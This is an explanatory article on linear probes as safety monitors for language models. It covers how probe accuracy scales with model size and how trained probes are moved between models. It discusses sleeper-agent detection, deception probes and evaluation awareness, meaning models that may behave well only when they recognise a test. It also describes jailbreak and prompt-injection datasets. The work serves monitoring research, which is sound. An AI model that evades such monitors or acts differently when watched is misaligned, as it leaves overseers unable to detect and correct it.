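# Do probe results from small language models hold for large ones, and what could a large interpretability programme achieve by 2030?

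## What a probe is, and what it means for its results to carry over

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to detect some property of the network's input. The property can be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun. In AI safety work, it is usually something a developer would want to know about at once, such as whether a statement is false or whether a user is asking for help with a crime. Probes take little compute to run, because the network has already computed the numbers they use as input. Most published probe results, however, come from language models that anyone can download, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Whether the results hold for the larger systems depends partly on which result is meant, because "the probe generalises" can mean at least four things, and a probe can generalise in one sense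 but not in another.

### How text becomes activations

A language model takes a piece of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that that token comes next. Tokens can be whole words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which operates entirely on lists of numbers.

A language model first replaces each token of the text with the list of numbers it learned for that token during training. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. An attention step brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's list, so the list for "bank" comes out differently after a mention of a river than after a mention of a loan. Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's list separately. Each step adds its output to the existing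 list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

The list at one layer for one token is an activation. The running list that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream, and most probes read it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, write one layer's work as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

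$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step has added its output. The activation at any layer is therefore the original lookup plus everything the layers so far have added. Anything an early layer passes to a later one must go through this stream, so it is a sensible place to look for information.

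A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) take in 3,584 numbers per token if they read one layer and 100,352 if they read every layer. No engineer decided what any of the numbers a probe reads should represent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process and the model's abilities come out of it. A probe is a way to find out whether some combination of these numbers represents a particular thing, such as falsehood.

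### Training a linear probe

The researcher collects texts and gives each one a label: 1 if the property is present, 0 if it is absent. The model processes every text, and the researcher saves the activation at a chosen layer, often at the last token, since attention has by then had the chance to gather information from all the tokens before it. The model itself stays as it was. Only the probe learns anything, and a linear probe is about as simple as a classifier can be:

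$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The activation is $h$, and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. The product $w \cdot h$ is the sum of each entry of the activation multiplied by its weight. The constant $b$ shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so the score can serve as a probability that the property is present.

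Suppose activations have only two entries, and the probe is meant to detect falsehood. Four statements produce the activations below (the numbers are invented), and the probe has $w = (2, -2)$ and $b = -2$.

| Statement | Label | Activation $h$ | $w \cdot h + b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0 | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | 0 | (3, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Paris is in Peru | 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
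| Cairo is in Norway | 1 | (4, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |

The first entry minus the second separates the true statements from the false ones, but neither entry does so alone. The first entry is 1 and 3 for the true statements and 2 and 4 for the false ones, so no cut-off separates them, and the second entry has the same problem. Researchers say that a model represents something "along a direction" when the information is in a particular weighted combination of entries like this one. Moving the activation in that direction shifts the probe's output towards "false".

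The standard training method, logistic regression, starts with all weights at zero, so every statement scores 0.5. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability given to the correct labels. In this example, the first adjustment moves $w$ in the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the average true activation, (2, 2), from the average false one, (3, 1), gives the same direction. Some researchers use that difference of averages as the probe, without further training.

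An example with four points in two dimensions is easy to picture but a little misleading, because a probe with 3,584 weights and a hundred training examples can fit almost any labelling, even one chosen by coin flips. Researchers therefore test probes on examples that weren't used in training.

Probes are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones scores of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request (the exception is 0.4 against 0.55), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Wu and Wei report their results as probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, or about 0.11 in this example.

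AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor in real use also needs a threshold. If it flags everything above 0.5, it catches two of the three harmful requests and also flags one of the three harmless ones, a false-positive rate of one third. Halving all six scores leaves the AUROC at 0.89 but lowers the highest score to 0.45, so the monitor flags nothing.

### What a high score leaves open

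A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the best-known check for this. They used ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers, and a task on which probes already did very well, labelling each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. ELMo cannot have learned these random assignments, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

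A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. An MLP probe, which can combine entries in more complicated ways, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe has much higher *selectivity*, Hewitt and Liang's term for the difference between real and control accuracy (26.0 points against 4.5). The MLP probe's score is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe did nearly as well on random tags. This is a large part of why researchers prefer linear probes. Checking selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), which suggests that probes on the first layer were relying on the identity of the word. Even with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word lists,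 a probe reached 96.3%.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to how the control task is built. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe would simply memorise each word's tag, and the task does not resemble language. This is a fair objection to how a particular selectivity figure is read, but a probe can still score 92.8% on meaningless labels. Researchers still use control tasks, with adjustments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that a probe trained on the real labels cannot beat its control just by detecting how far along the chain a state comes.

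Even if the probe passes and the information really is in the activations, the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021) explains why in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. Researchers train the model once, for its own task, and then train the probe on saved activations. This procedure does not connect the probe's success to the model's output. Belinkov writes that early work largely assumed the connection.

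To test it, one has to intervene. One method removes the probe's direction from the activation and lets the model carry on:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In the example above, this turns the activation of "Cairo is in Norway" from (4, 2) into (3, 3), the same as the activation of "Cairo is in Egypt", so a linear probe can no longer separate the two statements. If the model's answers change, it was relying on that direction. If they do not, the conclusion is less certain, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

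Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give a clear example of the difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses. They trained tiny two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate each position's nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the direction the probe used did not hurt the model's performance, but blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. However, other interventions in the same study suggest that nesting information helps to set up that link.

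Results on a more realistic model are similar but less clear. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, while the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. The team broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They then ranked the dictionary items twice, by how closely they line up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 items in common. Deleting shared items flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted, compared with 6% for items that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random items. When the team made the rankings on one half of the data and tested on the other,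 the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the direction of the effect looks reliable but its size is less certain.

The information a probe can read from a model doesn't always match what the model uses to answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studied errors in which a model fails to report a value that its prompt contains. A linear probe recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one; chance was about 2%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the model's answer, although probes could read hardly any count information from those activations.

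This matters less to someone who only wants an alarm than to someone who wants an explanation. Barez and colleagues do not count probing alone as mechanistic understanding, but they accept it for early detection. Their example is a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. A simple linear probe distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99, and no account of the mechanism was necessary. But it matters more for an alarm when the model changes, because if a model does not depend on a direction, a larger model could plausibly lack that direction and behave the same way.

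### Four claims under one word

The most modest claim is that the *recipe* carries over. The recipe is the choice of texts, labels, layer, probe type and training method, and the claim is that repeating it on a larger model produces a probe that works at least as well. Wu and Wei did this on 20 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model still needs a new probe, trained from scratch on that model's activations.

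The claim that the *trained probe* carries over, weights included, is much stronger. Larger models usually have longer activations, so a probe with 3,584 weights will not fit. Even if the lengths match, the probe may fail, because separately trained models start from different random numbers and nothing makes them store the same information in the same entry. For example, a second model might be identical to the two-entry example except that the entries have changed places. The false statements would then have activations (0, 2) and (2, 4), and the old probe would give both a score of 0.002, well below the 0.12 of the true ones. Its AUROC would drop from 1 to 0. Retraining would fix this by reversing the signs of the two weights. Using the old probe without retraining requires translating one model's activations into the other's.

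Another claim is that a probe carries over to *new inputs*, where the texts change but the model may stay the same. For example, a probe trained to detect falsehood in one-line statements about capital cities may have to detect it in a long conversation with an evasive user. Researchers call such a difference between training data and later data a distribution shift. Sharma and colleagues got contrasting results from two probes in one experiment on small models that match verbs to subjects. On unfamiliar sentences, the probe for whether the subject was singular or plural remained at least 99% accurate, but the probe for the number of distracting nouns between subject and verb became far worse than always guessing the average.

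The remaining claim is that a finding about models made with probes, such as "truth lies along one direction", also holds in larger models. A high AUROC on the larger model is only weak evidence for this. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and affects what the model does with it, so testing such a finding also requires interventions. They also caution that, although researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified.

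Some of these claims can easily hold while others fail. In the model with swapped entries, the recipe works and the finding holds, but the trained probe is worse than useless. A recipe can also succeed on a larger model because the new probe detects something that happens to correlate with falsehood in the test set, perhaps the rarity of certain words. The scores would then be excellent, but they wouldn't support the finding about truth, and the probe would probably fail on new inputs. Or the finding and the ranking of scores could hold while all the scores are so much lower that none reaches the old threshold.

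Outsiders mostly cannot check any of this on a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time, because a probe needs the model's activations. Those stay on the company's servers, and customers only send and receive text. Barez and colleagues note the same obstacle for research that compares models with one another, where closed models require methods that work from text alone. Outsiders therefore have to extrapolate from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and from whatever developers publish about their own probes. Belinkov points out that probe results support conclusions about the particular trained models tested, and that models tend to differ in their training data as well as their design, so extrapolation needs care even among open models. If a probe does better on a large model from one company than on a small model from another, size is only one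 possible reason.

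## How probe accuracy changes with the size of the model

When researchers repeat a probing recipe on a larger model, the new probe usually ranks examples better. The size of the improvement depends on the property, the model family and the number of labelled examples. Wu and Wei have the most systematic evidence, from 20 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. In their data, probe error falls so regularly with size that the errors for the smaller models in a family can often be used to predict the error for the next larger one. However, their largest model has only 72 billion parameters, and other researchers have found properties that don't follow the trend.

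### Datasets hard enough to show a trend

Size can only make a visible difference if probes on small models still make mistakes, and on many public safety datasets they make very few. Wu and Wei looked at 26 of these datasets and could test a simple classifier on 14 of them. The classifier uses the words and word pairs in a text and no language model, and its AUROC was at least 0.70 on all 14. On seven of the 14, a probe on a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) reached 0.90 or more after training on just 32 examples.

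To get harder data, they built six datasets of minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, but it becomes false if "Marine Corps" replaces "Army". "Marine Corps" is the right answer for someone else in the data, so the phrase alone is little help in telling whether a statement is true.

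- *Truth* consists of short factual statements like this one, covering 37 relations such as birthplace and political party.
- In *sycophancy*, a user makes one of these statements and the assistant agrees. The label says whether the statement was false.
- *Policy violation* shows the same content twice, each time with a different clause of a content policy. The content breaks only one of the two clauses.
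- *General harm* pairs a harmful request with a harmless twin. A question about printing passable "twenty pound" notes at home becomes harmless when those words change to "stage money".
- *Jailbreak* puts the same requests inside text that pushes a model to ignore its restrictions. One example in five also encodes the request, for instance with a cipher, so the deciding words do not appear in plain text.
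- *Prompt injection* hides the requests in an email, a web page or other data that an AI agent reads.

Each dataset has up to a million training labels and 36,000 test examples. In the truth and sycophancy data, no relation appears in both training and test, so a probe may have to judge who is married to whom after training only on other kinds of fact. The data isn't perfectly clean. For example, spelling reveals a lot about people's given names, and a text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 on that relation. Wu and Wei also didn't run control tasks of the kind Hewitt and Liang introduced.

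They trained two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activation at the end of the prompt. The other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score.

### The size law

Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in seven sizes. With a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe on truth falls from 0.18 on the smallest model (0.5B) to 0.056 on the largest (72B). Wu and Wei fit the seven errors with a power law:

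$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in billions. $A$ is the error the formula gives for a 1B model, here 0.15, and $\alpha$, here 0.22, sets how fast the error falls. Doubling the size of any model multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or 0.86. Going from 1B to 2B takes it from 0.15 to 0.13, and going from 32B to 64B takes it from 0.070 to 0.060. Wu and Wei work with error because on a chart of AUROC the second step looks like the start of a plateau, even though the proportional gain is the same. Every Qwen2.5 model lies within 0.012 of the curve.

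The same formula fits the other five datasets, with different constants. The table gives results for the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5. "Not reached" means a million labels were not enough.

| Dataset | Each doubling of size multiplies the error by | Labels for an error of 0.10, 7B model | Labels for an error of 0.10, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 3,000 | 780 |
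| Truth | 0.86 | not reached | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | not reached | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 220,000 | 88,000 |

Error fell with size in every combination of dataset and model family, for both probes, though in some it barely fell. For policy violation on Google's Gemma-4 models, $\alpha$ is 0.04, so each doubling in size removes less than 3% of the error.

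The truth error may fall with size partly because larger models know more. No probe can read Darnell's military record from a model that never learned it. Wu and Wei partly address this in the sycophancy data, where they kept a fact only if an assistant version of the smallest model judged both the true and the false statement correctly. Random guessing would pass that test a quarter of the time, so passing doesn't prove that the model knew the fact. Still, the sycophancy error falls faster with size than the truth error, and so does the error on general harm, which requires few obscure facts. Greater knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

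The best layer to probe was also at a similar relative depth in small and large models. The best single layer for the last-token truth probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at every Qwen2.5 size, for example layer 16 of 24 in the smallest model and layer 64 of 80 in the largest.

### The label law

A million labels is far more than most teams have. With few labels the error on every model is close to 0.5, and as labels accumulate it falls towards the floor $E(N)$ from the size law. Wu and Wei describe the descent like this:

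$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

$D$ is the number of labels, and $B$ is a constant, 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. The fraction is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that remains. With no labels it equals 1 and the error is 0.5. Because $D$ and $N$ enter the fraction only as $D\sqrt{N}$, a probe on a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap. The square root comes from the data. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the probe on the smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor, and the probe on the largest needed about 240.

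The 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters, so its floor is $0.15 \times 7.62^{-0.22}$, or about 0.096. With 10,000 labels, $D\sqrt{N}$ is about 10,000 × 2.76, or 27,600, so the fraction is 3,400/31,000, or 0.11. The remaining distance is 0.11 × 0.404, or 0.044. Adding this to the floor gives a predicted error of 0.14.

The measured error was higher, between 0.15 and 0.20, since this model needed about 16,000 labels to reach 0.15. The shared constant fits this model poorly. The formula predicts that the error will fall halfway to its floor with about 1,200 labels, but the model's own fitted curve puts the halfway point at about 2,100. Using 2,100 gives an error of 0.17. Across all 70 measurements on Qwen2.5, the label law is typically off by 0.030 (root mean square) and at most by 0.115, so it is less accurate than the size law. For the last-token probe, Wu and Wei had to add another constant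 because its error falls more gradually as labels are added.

The fitted laws are rough, but they can still help with planning. Suppose a team has up to 10,000 labels on the Qwen2.5 models up to 7B and wants a truth error of 0.13. The laws predict that the 7B model needs 14,900 labels to reach that error and the 14B model needs 7,230. If compute is measured as parameters times labels, the larger model needs slightly less, and the measurements agree. In 45 such cases where one option clearly needed less compute, the laws picked that option 33 times. A rule of thumb that moves to a larger model once the learning curve flattens picked it 26 times. However, a company that has to monitor a particular model usually can't swap it for a larger one, so the estimate of how many labels it needs is probably more useful than the choice of model.

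The laws also help in choosing a probe. The last-token probe does better with few labels and CC++ with many. Wu and Wei used the models up to 14B to predict that the two probes' curves would cross at 9,300 labels on the 32B model, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. With a million labels, the advantage of the more elaborate CC++ shrinks from 0.08 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to less than 0.005 on the two largest.

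### Predicting the next size up

Wu and Wei tested whether the size law, fitted to the smaller models in a family, could predict the error of the next larger one, because a curve that fits the models it was drawn through proves little. The law's predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Predictions from a straight line through the two largest known models were within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

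Those figures are for the largest numbers of labels. Of 702 predictions covering the next model's whole learning curve, including the part with few labels, 47% came within 0.02. Neighbouring sizes also don't differ much, so assuming no change works better than one might expect. The size law's predictions were within 25% of the true error 72% of the time, compared with 49% for assuming no change.

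The law did fairly well on the harder test of predicting across larger differences in model size. Wu and Wei used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, up to 3B, to predict probe errors for the 32B and 72B models when labels were plentiful. Of the 22 predictions, 68% were within 0.02 of the actual error, compared with 23% when assuming no change, though the uncertainty on that gap is large (9 to 77 percentage points).

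### Extending the law to a trillion parameters

Extrapolated to 1,000 billion parameters, the Qwen2.5 law for truth gives a floor of $0.15 \times 1000^{-0.22}$, or about 0.033. A model of that size would be about 14 times as large as the largest that Wu and Wei measured. The law mostly held over a larger jump, from 3B to 72B (a factor of 24), but those models all came from one developer and one generation. A margin of 0.02 either way would put the floor anywhere from 0.013 to 0.053.

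The choice of model family makes an even larger difference. Wu and Wei fitted the law separately to Qwen2.5, the newer Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 from the French company Mistral, and OLMo-3 from the Allen Institute for AI. The last column of the table extrapolates each family's line for the CC++ probe on truth.

| Family | Sizes measured | Largest | Each doubling multiplies the error by | Floor if the line continued to 1,000B |
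|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 9B | 0.76 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 31B | 0.79 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 72B | 0.86 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 32B | 0.89 | 0.046 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 14B | 0.93 | 0.052 |

The highest figure is more than six times the lowest. Some of this spread is noise from fitting a slope to too few sizes. When Wu and Wei used only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, they got values of $\alpha$ from −0.08 to 0.57, and the estimate settled only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. For Ministral-3 and OLMo-3, that ratio is less than five. But Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have steeper slopes than any range of Qwen2.5 sizes with a similar ratio, so some of the difference between families is real.

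Probe accuracy depends on training as well as model size. On OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error on truth fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released model, while the number of parameters stayed the same. Parameter count may partly be a proxy for capability. If so, a scaling law based on parameter count alone will miss the effect of longer or better training.

An error of 0.033 may also be worse in practice than it sounds. If the scores for true and false statements followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with that error would catch about 61% of the false statements at a false-positive rate of 1%. Wu and Wei refit their laws to the share of positives that a probe misses at this false-positive rate, and the laws fit about as well as they did for probe error.

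The main laws come from base models, but a deployed monitor reads a post-trained model, one that has had further training as an assistant. Wu and Wei tested whether the laws hold for post-trained models only with the last-token probe and only on truth. The trend held on the seven assistant versions of Qwen2.5, where $\alpha$ was 0.30, against 0.27 for the base models with the same number of labels. The constants did not carry over. The error was lower at every size, and laws fitted on the base models overestimated it in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. Two later post-trained Qwen models had slightly higher error than the base-model line, by about 0.005.

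Mixture-of-experts models complicate this further, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. Its error was 0.044, which is what the Qwen3.5 family's line predicts for an ordinary model of about 13 billion parameters. The line predicts 0.028 for an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one with 3 billion. A probe would therefore probably be less accurate on a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model than the formula predicts from its total size. Wu and Wei tested only five mixture-of-experts models, none above 48 billion parameters, and again used only the last-token probe on truth.

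They did not test distribution shift, apart from the held-out relations. A floor measured on test data that matches the training data may be a poor guide to performance under such shift. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1B to 27B, score near-perfectly on clean data, but that their scores fall more on the larger models when the writing style changes.

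### Deception and evaluation awareness

An earlier study of deception, *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), found a trend in the same direction as Wu and Wei's laws, but on much less evidence. It used six models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters: four assistant versions of Qwen2.5 and two versions that the company DeepSeek had trained further to reason. Each model wrote persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and the team trained a logistic regression on the model's final-token activations to tell the two apart. Accuracy stayed below 0.7 on the models under about 3B, and reached about 0.8 on the 7B and 14B assistant models and 0.9 on the DeepSeek 7B model.

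Each model wrote its own data, so the experiment varied the data as well as the size of the model. An evaluator judged 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses to be deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. The team filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, but a small model's remaining arguments may still be less clearly deceptive than a large model's. Accuracy also rose unevenly with size. Going from 7B to 14B added little, while reasoning training at 7B added about ten percentage points. Boxo and colleagues doubt that a model arguing for a wrong answer when told to is a good example of deception.

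A much bolder claim concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a safety test from ordinary use. Developers worry about it because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "clear power-law scaling" of this ability across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and proposes using this trend to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

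The team built its probes by subtracting average activations, as in the four-statement example earlier, using 203 contrasting prompts. A typical prompt is a direct question to the model about whether it is being evaluated. They then scored the probe from each layer on 400 other prompts and kept each model's best layer. They measured success by how far the AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction.

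This procedure favours the probes. The team chose the best layer using the same data it used to calculate the reported score, and larger models generally have more layers, so they get more chances at a high score. The team also counted distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranks tests *below* ordinary prompts, with an AUROC of 0.2, does as well as one with 0.8. That is reasonable for testing whether some information is present, but the first probe would fail as an alarm. Results also varied with prompt format. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the default template gave a substantially higher peak than two alternatives.

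The power law is hard to find in the paper, which shows a smoothed trend line and states no exponent. Distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law would have to stop holding at some size, whereas Wu and Wei's error can keep shrinking towards zero. The Qwen models did not improve with size, and the team removed them from the main analysis, suggesting that they had already seen some evaluation data. Wu and Wei's longest and most regular series comes from one of the Qwen families, Qwen2.5. Ten named models remain in the main analysis, and the team itself describes one of them, Gemma-3-27B, as an outlier. At most, this evidence shows that larger models in some families may represent the difference between tests and ordinary use more clearly. It doesn't support a forecast for a model of any particular size, still less a forecast of deception.

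### Properties that stop improving

Probes can read some information from models of modest size, and read it no more accurately from larger ones. One example is the pairing of names with tasks in a prompt, which a coding agent has to track. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models lists of such pairs followed by distracting text, then asked for the task paired with one of the names. They trained probes on a fixed middle layer of the Pythia models, whose intermediate training checkpoints are public. With six pairs, picking one of the listed tasks at random is right 17% of the time.

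On the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probes ended training at or barely above that baseline. On the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, they reached 65% to 71%, with little difference between the three sizes, although the largest model is about seven times the size of the smallest. Under Wu and Wei's law for truth on Qwen2.5, a similar increase in size would cut the error by about a third.

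Three models is a small sample, and a fixed middle layer may not be the best choice at every size. The plateau may also simply reflect how well the models do the task. In a related set of trials, the fully trained 1.4B and 6.9B models both answered correctly about 32% of the time, and if the larger model is no better at the task, there is less reason to expect a better probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha also report results for OLMo-2, where the 13B model ended closer to its baseline than the 1B model did, but their release omits the code that produced those probes, so readers cannot check how they chose the layers.

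Even for a single property, the trend can depend on which activations the probe uses. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models from 0.6B to 14B for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They first probed the activations at the word itself, in a sentence that asked nothing about it. Then they asked about the spelling and probed the activation just before the model answered. They measured accuracy above a baseline that used only simple properties of the word, such as its length.

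In all 16 models, the word's own activations contained information about its first, last and most frequent letters, but the amount did not reliably increase with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.47 (p = 0.066) for the last letter and close to zero or slightly negative for the other two. Around 70% of this information was already in the list of numbers that the model looks up before its first layer. At the answer position, the correlation was 0.73 for the last letter and 0.72 for the most frequent one. The increase at that position came entirely from the second half of the network, while a smaller peak in the early layers looked the same at every size.

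In the smallest model, a probe could read less information at the answer position after the question was asked (26 points above the baseline) than from the word's own activations (31 points). In Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, it could read more at the answer position (43 points against 34). Acharya and colleagues leave open whether larger models derive new information at that position or only convert what they already hold into a form that a linear probe can read. The same uncertainty applies to Wu and Wei's last-token probe, which also reads at the point where the model is about to reply. Part of that probe's improvement with size may come from what larger models do with a statement at that point, and Wu and Wei's experiments do not separate this from what the models store about the statement itself.

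## Moving a trained probe from a small model to a large one

A probe trained on a small model won't work on a larger one without changes, because separately trained models differ in the length and layout of their activations. Each activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, for example, and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B.

Researchers can apply a probe unchanged to a model made by training the original one further, because the new model keeps the same width and starts from the same coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies base models' probes, unchanged, to distilled models, which were trained further on another model's outputs. The probes still work, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts has rotated. For separately trained models, researchers first have to learn a mapping from one model's activations to the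 other's.

### Fitting the map and carrying the probe across

The researcher runs the same ordinary text through both models and saves a pair of activations, one from each, at matching points in the text. No labels are necessary. The next step is to fit an affine map, a matrix $M$ plus a constant vector $c$, that predicts the small model's activation $h_S$ from the large model's activation $h_L$:

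$$h_S \approx M h_L + c$$

It may seem odd to map from large to small when the probe has to travel the other way. But the probe only knows how to score small-model activations, so the large model's activations have to be put into that form. Substituting the map into the probe's formula gives:

$$w \cdot h_S + b \;\approx\; w \cdot (M h_L + c) + b \;=\; (M^\top w) \cdot h_L + (w \cdot c + b)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the large model, with weights $M^\top w$ and constant $w \cdot c + b$. Once these are computed, the small model is no longer needed.

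Take the falsehood probe from the four-statement example, with $w = (2, -2)$ and $b = -2$, and suppose the large model's activations have three entries. Suppose also that fitting on ordinary text gave this map:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The moved probe has weights $M^\top w = (-2, 2, 0)$ and constant $2 \times 1 - 2 \times 0 - 2 = 0$.

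| Statement | Large-model activation | Translated to the small model | Moved probe, before the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | −2 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | (2, 1, 1) | (3, 3) | −2 |
| Paris is in Peru | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Cairo is in Norway | (1, 2, 1) | (4, 2) | 2 |

These scores are the same as on the small model, and the researcher used no labels from the large one. Real maps are only approximate, and they are much bigger. The toy map has eight numbers, which four suitable texts would be enough to determine. A map between the two Gemma models has about 8.3 million numbers.

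Steering vectors need the opposite map, from the small model to the large one. Steering a model means adding a direction to its activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. Because a steering vector is a difference between activations, the map's constant cancels out and only its matrix is needed. Researchers fit the two maps separately or jointly, rather than inverting one, because a matrix between spaces of different widths has no exact inverse.

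If the map comes from ordinary least squares or ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), the formula also implies that moving the probe is equivalent to scoring all the unlabelled text with the small model's probe, then fitting a linear model on the large model's activations to reproduce those scores. The scores serve as labels, including any mistakes, so the training step needs no human labels. Human labels are still needed to check the result on the large model.

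### Results within one model family

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested affine maps between models in three pairs: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models in each pair share a tokenizer and training data. The team trained the maps in both directions at once, penalising any difference between an original activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back.

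Model stitching tests such a map by running one model's early layers, translating the resulting activation, and running the other model's later layers on it. Stitching GPT-2 small into medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The larger model's later layers could use the translated activations but couldn't make up for what the small model lacked. For Gemma, stitching 2B into 9B gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). Stitching 9B into 2B, which is the translation a moved probe relies on, did less damage, with a loss of 2.73.

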